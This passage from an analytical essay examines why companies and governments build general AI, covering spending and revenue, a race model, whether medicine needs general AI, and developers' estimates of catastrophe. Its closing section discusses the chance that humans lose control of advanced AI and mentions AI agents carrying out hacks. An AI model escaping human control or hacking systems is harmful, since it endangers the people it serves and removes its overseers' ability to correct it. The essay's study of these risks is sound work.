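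The companies had a practical reason for such an odd definition. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to general AI, so both sides needed to know when those rights would end, and profit is easier to measure than intelligence. The threshold is therefore evidence of how Microsoft protected its return, but offers little evidence of what OpenAI's founders hoped to build. The exclusion of general AI is evidence that profit was not the founders' only concern, because a company that cared only about money would not normally withhold its most valuable product from its main investor.

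OpenAI gave up a good part of its earlier protection in October 2025, while it was restructuring to raise much more money. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that independent experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have built general AI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights until 2032 even if the experts confirmed the claim.

### What the companies spend and earn

Five companies plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, up to $88 billion. The total is not far below the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence. Some of the money will pay for ordinary cloud services, warehouses and rockets, but AI accounts for most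 of the recent growth. The four largest spenders invested 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion on data centres, leases and energy, much of it in future years, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

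The revenue comes mostly from office work, especially programming. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that 80% of it came from customers who pay by usage, and that more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over twelve months. Anthropic's operating costs were slightly higher than its revenue, at about $17 billion, and more than half went on computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that the company has no advertising business and owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. These three companies compete with Anthropic but also resell its models, and its payments for computing return part of what they invest in data centres.

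OpenAI sells to a wider public. Its growth this year came from programming tools, subscriptions and a new advertising business, according to Sina's *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Reports of its annualized revenue conflict, unless they measure different things. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it near $70 billion in late September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a lower figure and says it had not changed in two months. Either figure is large enough to attract investors who have no interest in the future of the human mind.

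It may not be large enough to justify the spending. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year on the $828 billion, and the equipment lasts five years. The companies would then need to earn about $218 billion a year for five years, after running costs, from the spending of 2026 alone. This estimate is crude because buildings outlast chips and the companies have other ways to profit from AI, such as better advertising. But $218 billion is more than four times the lower estimate of OpenAI's yearly revenue, and OpenAI has to pay its costs out of that revenue. Four of the five companies spent more in the third quarter than they generated in cash, and worries about this helped cut the value of technology shares by more than $1 trillion in one day in October.

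The companies offer investors a chance of an enormous return but don't promise any particular return. In 2018 Altman was considering a plan that would let large companies earn up to 50 times what they invested in OpenAI. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI presented the caps as a restraint, but they also show how much the founders thought general AI might earn, since people rarely cap returns they don't expect. Musk claimed in his lawsuit that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove the caps.

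Anthropic's recent share sale shows how this works without a cap. The company warned in its prospectus that losses would continue. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that investors still paid a record $81.3 billion in November. They briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, about 60 times its yearly revenue at the first-half pace, though revenue was growing so fast that the multiple soon fell. Investors who pay this much are betting that AI will do far more of the world's work than it does now.

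The profit motive therefore depends on some of the same beliefs as the hope for cures. An investor has to expect machines capable enough to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, even without wanting to live to 150. Someone who expected AI to remain no more than a useful programming tool might well have stopped investing by now.

### What goes to medicine

The same companies and their founders spend far less on medicine. OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's dangers, but did not say when it would spend the money. Brockman testified that OpenAI spends twice that on computing every year. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, raised $600 million in 2025, about 0.3% of what Alphabet may invest in 2026. Zuckerberg and Chan's philanthropic organisation, which is separate from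 Meta, planned to spend about $1 billion a year on biology, or 0.7% of Meta's planned investment.

These small shares don't prove that the talk of cures is insincere. Like the founder who hopes to cure her father's disease, a builder who sees general AI as the quickest route to cures would spend nearly all their money on data centres. A builder who wants only profit would do the same.

How a company shares out its scarce computing power would be better evidence. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply. A company in that position has to turn down some uses of its models. If it served a tuberculosis laboratory ahead of a bank that would pay more, it would be giving up money for health. Similarly, someone who cares mostly about patients and expects AI to discover many drugs within a few years has a reason to pay now for the clinics needed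 to test them.

Profit may also eventually pay for medicine. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its foundation's stake in the business was worth about $130 billion, and Brockman put it at up to $200 billion in May. He told the court that the company has a partnership to speed up research on Alzheimer's disease, and he described the foundation's wealth as a success for the original mission. If the foundation eventually spends most of its money on health, that description will be reasonable. For now, the stake is mostly shares whose value depends on selling AI to businesses, so the foundation has the same interest in OpenAI's growth as any other shareholder.

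### Builders in China, and governments

If transhumanist hopes from California explained the investment, people with little exposure to those hopes should be less eager to build general AI. Chinese companies offer a partial test. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, and told the business outlet 36Kr that year that his main motive was curiosity. He saw little commercial case for basic research on AI, and compared his company to a household that buys a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. In a second interview in 2024, he added a patriotic reason, saying that Chinese companies had long made money from technology invented by others and that it was time for them to contribute.

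In February 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, told investors that general AI was the company's main aim in AI, and that it could create the world's largest industry because wages make up about half of the world's output. That September he said superintelligence might solve medical problems, invent new materials and make interstellar travel possible. Zhipu and MiniMax, two smaller companies that also aim to build general AI, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have outside investors to satisfy.

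So Chinese builders give much the same mix of reasons as American ones, though Liang puts curiosity and national pride first and Wu puts money first. This suggests the investment doesn't depend on any one belief. But Wu's list of benefits closely resembles Hassabis's or Amodei's, so he may share their hopes or have borrowed their language. DeepSeek also started after ChatGPT had shown what such systems could do, so we can't tell from its example whether anyone would have begun without the early believers.

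Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, is a better example of someone who invests without the hope of surpassing human limits. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was nonsensical for companies to announce that they had reached general AI, and that 10% annual economic growth would be a better sign of success. He has since overseen some of the largest investments in the history of computing. Whatever he privately hopes, he can justify these investments to shareholders without mentioning longer lives or greater minds.

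Governments mostly talk about strength. China's national AI plan, published in July 2017, called AI a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth, and set a goal of leading the world in it by 2030. The plan also mentioned health care and the needs of an ageing population. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for American "global AI dominance", which requires other countries to fall behind. The order's stated purposes were "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", the first of which could include almost anything.

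Each side's ambitions have helped to drive the other's. When Musk read about the Chinese plan in 2017, he forwarded the news to Brockman and Sutskever and warned that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a plan for OpenAI to become a for-profit company and eventually a government project. But the Chinese government may have wanted less than they feared. Its 2025 "AI Plus" policy is mostly about spreading existing AI through factories, hospitals and offices, which does not require general AI.

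### How two companies can end up in a race neither wants

Rivalry can make companies do what none would choose if they could decide together. Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same pace, they share it equally. Either company can race by spending an extra $20 billion to move faster. If only one races, it takes $90 billion of the market and leaves $10 billion for the other. The table shows what each company gains, in billions of dollars.

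| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gains 50, B gains 50 | A gains 10, B gains 70 |
| A races | A gains 70, B gains 10 | A gains 30, B gains 30 |

If B holds back, A gains 70 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gains 30 by racing and 10 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and gain 30 each, although each would have gained 50 if both had held back.

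Suppose now that each company that races creates a risk of an accident that would hurt both, with an expected cost of $15 billion to each. If A races alone, it gains $55 billion, which is still more than the $50 billion it would gain if neither raced. If both race, each bears the risk from both and gains 30 − 30 = 0. A company that held back while the other raced would do worse, at 10 − 15 = −$5 billion. So both still race and gain nothing, when they could have had $50 billion each. In this example they stop racing only when the expected cost of the risk reaches $20 billion, because each company ignores the harm it does to the other. Each also ignores any harm to everyone else.

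A similar logic came up repeatedly in the trial. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the first companies to reach general AI might control most of the world's economic activity, and that stakes this large might make safety a secondary concern. As long as nobody has solved the problem of making AI safe, he said, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". When questioned by a lawyer, Russell said the same incentives would apply to Musk if his company Tesla were developing general AI. Musk agreed in court that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, including at his own company, xAI.

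TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk made the same argument when he left OpenAI in 2018, telling staff that it was pointless for the sheep to insist on safety if the wolves did not. Brockman is Musk's opponent, but his account fits what Musk has done since.

Real companies have options that the table leaves out. They can talk, sign agreements and ask governments to bind them all, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish a rival that breaks its word. The example also assumes that being first is worth a great deal. If customers can easily switch to a second company a few months later, racing gains little. A company that races may also want to do so whatever its rivals do, in which case talk of rivalry is an excuse.

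A wish for cures alone would not produce this kind of race. If A cares only that someone finds a cure for cancer, it gains as much when B finds one, and could leave B to pay for the research. A might still hurry to save patients who would otherwise die in the meantime, as Amodei's story about his father suggests he would, but it would not need to be first. A cure from DeepMind would have worked as well as one from OpenAI, so when OpenAI's founders worried that DeepMind would succeed, they were worried about who would control general AI.

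### Rivalry needs a prize

People who think hopes and ideologies drive the building of general AI have a good reply to this. Rivalry doesn't give companies something to win or explain why one of them starts first, and a race needs both.

The two-company example supports them. Racing costs $20 billion and gains a company 40% of the market whether or not its rival races. If the market is worth less than $50 billion, that share is worth less than $20 billion, and neither company races. Rivalry can make companies spend more on winning a market than they would like, but only if somebody believes there is a market to win.

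The potential rewards of building general AI are clear now, but they were not in 2010, when Hassabis and his colleagues founded DeepMind. They found their first backer through people who expected superhuman AI. By 2015, such believers had supplied both the idea of those rewards and a competitor, since Altman could point to DeepMind as the rival. Rivalry can explain why Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, but only because some people had already set out to build general AI for other reasons.

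Believing that general AI is possible is different from wanting it to lift human limits. In his May 2015 email, Altman expressed the belief and a fear about Google, but no wish for a longer life or a greater mind. Brockman reported in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that general AI might arrive within ten years, and that these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The belief was enough to interest them, whether or not they also wanted to surpass human limits. The transhumanists may therefore have mattered more because they persuaded others to expect general AI than because of what they wanted it to do.

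General AI might also have begun as a commercial project without them. Google was already using machine learning to improve search and advertising, and companies that make a successful product more general tend to find new customers for it. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that the earliest ideas about artificial neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. If he was right, researchers at some large company would probably have found the same approach once chips were fast enough, without needing a philosophy to pursue it. We can't know how much later that would have been.

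The growth of spending since then is easier to explain. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows large cloud companies investing $97 billion in 2020, $154 billion in 2023 (the year after ChatGPT appeared), $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. OpenAI's own computing bill rose from $30 million in 2017 to about $50 billion a year, according to Brockman. The number of paying customers, the ability of the systems and each company's worry about the others all grew in that time, whereas people's fear of death and love of discovery did not grow more than a thousandfold, as OpenAI's bill did. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much.

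This growth fits Amodei's remark that market forces drive AI's basic development. He gave this as a reason for talking more about dangers than benefits, because he thought he could affect the dangers much more than he could affect whether the technology arrived. That view is convenient for him, because it makes his company's decision to build AI seem less important.

The builders' hopes still have some effect on the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company's prospectus refers to an "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society" alongside its accounts. Anthropic also warns investors there that many employees joined because of its safety mission and might leave if they felt it no longer lived up to its values. Companies have to disclose such risks, and lawyers tend to list as many as they can. But if the warning is accurate,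 Anthropic could not replace its mission with a promise of high pay and keep the same staff.

A founder's own motives might also matter more if money became scarce. Anthropic's seven founders hold most of the power over the company through a special class of shares, and Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way. Ordinary investors who lose faith in AI can sell their shares, which makes it harder for the company to raise money, but they can't outvote these founders. A founder who wanted only profit would then probably cut back, while one who wanted cures, greater minds or to be first might keep building until the cash ran out.

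## Do curing disease and lengthening life require general AI?

Someone who only wants to cure a disease has no reason to build general AI if narrow AI would find the cure about as soon. Narrow AI looks good enough for many individual diseases, and several drugs it helped find or design have reached the last stage of human trials. General AI might help more with curing most diseases within a decade or stopping ageing, although much of the delay there comes from experiments that intelligence alone can't speed up. The only goal that requires general AI by definition is building machines that exceed the human mind.

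Doctors have cured many diseases without AI, so few people would say that narrow AI could never cure a particular disease. The builders of general AI claim that it would find cures much sooner, or would cure diseases that we might otherwise never cure.

### Amodei's argument from scarce talent

*Machines of Loving Grace* contains the fullest version of this claim by a builder. In it Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks. It could run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His argument about biology has five steps:

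1. A few discoveries drive most progress in biology. Amodei estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene editor CRISPR. Together these arguably account for more than half of all progress.
2. Such discoveries are rare because talented, creative researchers are rare. With many more of them, the rate could rise tenfold or more.
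3. AI could supply these researchers, because a company could run so many copies of one system.
4. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so the copies could pursue them at the same time.
5. The next 50 to 100 years of progress could therefore fit into 5 to 10.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Amodei supports this step by noting that the same few people often make several of the discoveries, which suggests skill, and that many successful projects were small and cheap. But a scientist who has made one discovery can also more easily attract money and good students, which helps with the next.

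Amodei adds that many discoveries could have come years earlier. He writes that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. In the 1980s, though, they had seen only some oddly repetitive DNA. They did not show that it belonged to an immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. Most of the delay came before anyone knew what CRISPR was, and finding that out took experiments as well as ideas.

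Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods. He thinks people who doubt AI's value to biology are picturing a program that analyses data instead. Narrow AI isn't enough for what he has in mind, even though he considers AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, one of the best examples so far of AI transforming biology. He expects general AI to help design more tools like it.

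### What intelligence can't hurry

Amodei concedes that factors other than talent also slow biology. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so an animal experiment can take months and a human one years, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. The body is also so complicated that the effect of any one part is hard to isolate. Good data are scarce too. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* reports that the main public database holds over 250 million protein sequences, but fewer than 0.1% have experimental evidence of what the protein does. Clinical trials are also subject to rules that Amodei thinks add needless delay. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells, but he doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year.

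Human trials limit how much time AI could save by speeding up drug discovery, as a rough calculation shows. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time from choosing a biological target to having a drug ready for further testing at three to five years. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that a cancer drug then spends 10.8 years on average in human trials. If the first stage takes four years, the two stages together take 14.8. An AI that did the first stage ten times as fast would save 3.6 years, or about a quarter of the total. Even if it did that stage instantly, the trials would still take 10.8 years on average.

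Amodei has a partial answer. The calculation leaves out the basic research done before anyone chooses a target, and he expects the largest gains there. Many drugs can also go through trials at the same time, so more could arrive each year even if each took as long as before. But a cancer drug that entered trials in year five of his ten-year forecast would not finish them until about year sixteen, so the forecast also needs trials to become much faster. Better drugs would help, because researchers need fewer patients to detect a large benefit than a small one.

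Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to remarks Amodei made in an interview, separates a drug's chance of success from the speed of its trial. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and most AI work in biology aims to reduce that figure. Speed depends on how the trial is run, and a better molecule doesn't automatically make it faster. The article also argues that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early trials, before it can design much better drugs. If so, general AI would also have to wait for data from those trials.

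### AI that helps scientists without replacing them

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre questions whether new medicines require general AI rather than less general systems. He thinks less general systems can make workers more productive, and that general AI adds the ability to replace them one for one. Amodei's virtual biologist is such a replacement, so the two largely agree about what general AI would add but disagree about whether medicine needs it.

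*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes another alternative, called Scientist AI. Most leading companies are building agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. A Scientist AI would be designed only to understand the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how probable each answer to a question is. If two theories disagreed about why a tumour resists a drug, a researcher could ask what each possible experiment would probably show, then run the one most likely to tell the theories apart. The system could help in this way without having a cure, or anything else, as its goal.

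Scientist AI could know as much about biology, chemistry and medicine as any general system, so it is not narrow AI. It counts as general AI if "intellectual work" means only answering questions about a project, but not if it includes carrying the project out. Bengio and colleagues also describe ways to make agents less dangerous: limiting their knowledge to one field, restricting what they can do, and letting them plan only a short way ahead. An agent that searched for antibiotics under all three limits would be close to Aguirre's "Tool AI".

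Amodei could object that a machine that waits for questions would still depend on scarce human scientists to ask them. But his own argument partly supports Scientist AI. If biology is mainly short of good ideas, a system that suggested them would provide much of the benefit, and people could still run the experiments. Agents would help more if the shortage is of labour, but they would soon have to wait for laboratories, animals and patients. An agent's clearest advantage is that it could notice a question nobody had asked and pursue it for weeks.

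Bengio and colleagues describe a research plan, so nobody yet knows how well a Scientist AI would perform compared with the best agents. They also recognise that such a system might develop agency unintentionally, and suggest ways to prevent this. Someone who wants cures soon could reasonably doubt that a Scientist AI will be ready in time, whereas specialised systems already have a track record.

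### The record of specialised systems

A protein's shape largely determines what it can do, and finding one shape by experiment could take years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids, and it won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold shows that narrow AI can solve a problem people had failed to solve for decades, though knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug.

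Researchers can build leading AI tools for biology without aiming to build general AI. AlphaFold came from a company with that aim, but researchers at the University of Washington created RFdiffusion, a leading system for designing new proteins, without it. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026), Biohub, the institute that Zuckerberg and Chan fund, released another specialised system in May 2026, with a map of 6.8 billion proteins and 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub says the system can compress years of protein research into hours or days. That would be a large gain, though protein research is only one part of the work of curing disease and lengthening life.

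Specialised AI has also found possible drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how a neural network trained to predict which chemicals kill bacteria searched large collections of compounds and identified halicin, a potential antibiotic. Other drugs have gone further. A new drug normally passes through three phases of human trials: the first mainly tests safety, the second looks for signs of benefit, and the third tests the benefit in a larger group. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists these among the most advanced candidates in November 2026:

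| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Results so far | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Plaque psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds, alongside physics simulations | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients in phase 3, against 11–13% on placebo | American regulator's decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Found the target and designed the molecule | Lung capacity rose by 98 mL on the top dose in phase 2 and fell by 20 mL on placebo | Phase 3 results in about October 2029 |
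| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody's binding and how long it lasts | Phase 3 under way | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the closest to approval, and it looks like a good drug. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients in one trial, compared with 14% for a rival pill. But it acts on a target that scientists already knew, and a senior researcher at Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, said he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug".

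Rentosertib is more relevant to Amodei's argument because specialised AI found its target as well as the molecule. A lead investigator says nobody had previously linked this target, a protein called TNIK, to fibrosis. The company, Insilico Medicine, went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. One might have expected this sort of discovery to need a virtual biologist. However, the phase 2 trial lasted only 12 weeks and had 71 patients spread across placebo and different doses, so the result could easily shrink in the phase 3 trial of about 320 patients.

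Results for AI-discovered drugs as a group are less encouraging. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that nearly 90% of them succeed in phase 1, compared with 40–65% of drugs historically, but only about 40% succeed in phase 2, which is no better than usual. The phase 2 figure is uncertain because few AI-discovered drugs have completed that phase. The higher success rate in phase 1 may be partly due to the choice of projects, since most of these drugs act on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely.

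There have also been clear failures. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions a candidate for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that a drug from Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, showed limited efficacy.

These results suggest that AI has so far been better at making safe molecules than at predicting whether acting on a particular target will help patients. General AI might do better, because it could study the disease itself and not just the molecule. But narrow AI's failures don't show that it would, since human scientists have general intelligence and most of the drugs they choose also fail.

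### General models begin to design proteins

In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its general models could do some of this specialised work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes designs that the models produced by reasoning and writing ordinary computer code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five human target proteins. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences for these shapes and chose which candidates to test.

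OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of the designs in a laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding to their target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for one target and only one for another. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the overall rate with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper, though different targets could explain some of the gap. In a second experiment, the models redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound to their target. This task is probably easier because it starts from a protein that already binds.

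The general models did better in some computer tests. In building a protein around a required structure, OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on that task, but GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how small molecules fit into proteins in 93% of cases, compared with 50% for a specialised program, DiffDock-L. The models were weak at AlphaFold's task of predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. High scores on such tests may also be a poor guide to laboratory results. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, cautioned that computer tests in this field are "often of limited value".

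This is good evidence that general models are catching up with specialised ones and have passed them on some tasks. But it doesn't show that protein design requires general AI, because specialised models could already do it. The experiment also didn't measure which approach finds drugs faster. That would require comparing scientists who use specialised tools with a general AI that uses the same tools, and testing whether the proteins each designs are safe and beneficial as well as whether they bind.

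Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had more or less reached general AI. If he is right, a builder who wants only cures already has general AI, and could stop making more powerful systems and spend the money on using GPT-6 in laboratories and hospitals. To justify going on, the builder would have to show that cures depend on an even more capable system rather than on better data or faster trials.

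Whether curing a disease requires general AI seems to depend on how well scientists already understand it. For psoriasis, they knew which protein to block but still needed a good molecule, and narrow AI could help find one. For Alzheimer's disease, they still disagree about which process to target, and a system that could connect findings from many fields might help a lot. Someone who wants to cure most diseases has a stronger reason to build general AI than someone who wants to cure one, because there are thousands of diseases and each narrow tool needs its own data and experts.

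### Stopping ageing

Nobody has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing in humans, with or without AI. The case for general AI is stronger for ageing than for most diseases, because ageing affects every organ and biologists don't agree on its causes. A company can train a narrow system to find molecules that block a known protein, but training one to stop ageing is much harder when nobody can say what it should predict.

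Even so, people are already using narrow AI on parts of the problem. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company Altman invested in, built a specialised model called GPT-4b micro to redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Some researchers hope to rejuvenate old tissue this way. In *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*, oskarpearson reports that the new proteins produced more than 50 times as much of the stem-cell markers in laboratory dishes as the natural versions did. This doesn't show that the proteins would lengthen life, but if the approach works, it could slow or reverse some of the effects of ageing without general AI.

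A treatment for ageing would take longer to confirm than a treatment for any ordinary disease. If an AI invented a treatment tomorrow that let people live to 150, and doctors gave it to a group of 60-year-olds, it would be more than sixty years before any of them passed the longest human life on record, 122 years. Amodei acknowledges a version of this problem in a footnote, saying that we might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he considers without yet knowing it.

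Scientists could get an earlier answer from measurements that predict how long someone will live, such as chemical changes to their DNA. But they would first have to follow people for years to check that treatments that improve the measurement also lengthen life. A treatment could lengthen someone's life before anyone has proved that it works, but without proof he might choose the wrong one, or a harmful one, from several that look promising.

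Ageing research is a speculative reason to want general AI. Such an AI might find an approach that people would miss for a century. It might instead produce a hundred plausible treatments in its first year, and nobody, including the AI, could tell which ones worked without waiting to see their effects.

### Exceeding the human mind

People who want to improve their own thinking may not need general AI. Merge Labs and Neuralink are developing brain interfaces, which may need only a narrow AI system that decodes brain signals. Drugs or gene therapies that improve memory would present much the same problems as other medicines. General AI might speed up this research, but here too other tools could take its place.

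For someone who wants machines that think better than people, a narrower system is no substitute, because the machine itself is the goal. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, but it would satisfy hardly anyone who hopes for greater minds. A Scientist AI might satisfy some of them. Musk said that xAI's purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe, and a machine that explained the universe without ever acting in it would achieve this. But it would disappoint someone who wants a successor to humanity, with aims and a life of its own.

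A builder who hopes both to cure disease and to create greater minds can therefore claim that curing disease requires general AI, when only the second hope requires it. The builder may be sincere, since someone who believes that a superhuman mind would cure every disease may never have had a reason to consider the two hopes separately.

### What refusing a narrower route would reveal

Amodei and Hassabis have both praised or built narrow tools for biology while continuing to work on general AI. This tells us little about their motives, because neither ever said he wanted only one cure. No single narrow system would defeat most diseases or solve "everything else", so they can welcome AlphaFold and pursue general AI without contradicting themselves.

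We would learn more from a builder's refusal if the builder had said in advance what would change their mind. Suppose the founder who wants to cure her father's disease says she needs general AI because narrow AI can't find new targets. If rentosertib succeeds in 2029, that reason will be much weaker. She might then slow down, or explain why TNIK was an unusually easy case. If she instead says the real obstacle was always clinical trials, and later that it was always the cost of manufacturing, we should begin to suspect that the cure isn't what keeps her building general AI.

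We still wouldn't know why a developer is building general AI. If she fears that a rival would build it less safely, she could still care about curing disease as much as she says.

Her refusal also would not show that her beliefs about medicine are false, because she may have a second motive and still be right that general AI is the fastest route to a cure.

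## Do developers underestimate the chance of losing control, and does hope play a part?

Nobody can show directly that developers underestimate the chance of losing control, because nobody knows what the chance is. Most company leaders who give an estimate give a higher one than the typical AI researcher does. Still, there are reasons to suspect that developers underestimate some dangers, and hope is probably one of several causes. Hope seems more likely to mislead developers about how much their own company adds to the danger than about the overall danger.

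### The figures they give

People who work on AI call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe their p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several of these estimates. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another from a former Google DeepMind researcher.

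| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Doom |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | One in three | AI killing humanity within ten years |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Doom |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Doom |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
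| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Doom |

Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control itself. Hubinger's estimate covers only the death of everyone within the next ten years, but humans could lose control and survive. Amodei's could include a terrorist using AI to make a plague while humans keep full control of the AI. So none of these figures is quite an estimate of loss of control, and we can't use them to rank people by how likely they think it is. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling."

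Hassabis and Altman spoke about the danger in the autumn of 2026 without giving a probability. Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacks by AI agents were "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He expected bigger hacks within a year or two if security did not catch up, but said that AI systems were not yet powerful enough to do major damage. Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

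In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objected to putting a single number on the risk. He wrote that building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. "With the right choices," he wrote, "we can make [the risks] very small." This doesn't contradict his older estimate of 10–25%. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that people make the right choices, leaving a 1% risk, and a 20% chance that they don't, leaving a 75% risk. His overall estimate would then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 75%, or about 16%. But a reader who remembers only that the risk can be "very small" will think disaster is much less likely than one who remembers the 16%.

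### What other researchers have estimated

The largest survey on the question dates from October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the average was 9%. For direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

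One of these wordings comes close to loss of control. Asked for the chance that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something similar, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Among those whom Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing such an outcome in any way, only 47% did. The broader event includes the narrower one, so it can't be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, and so small a gap could be chance. Still, nothing in the answers suggests that people lowered their estimates for the narrower event. We would expect no such adjustment if Hinton is right that they were reporting a feeling.

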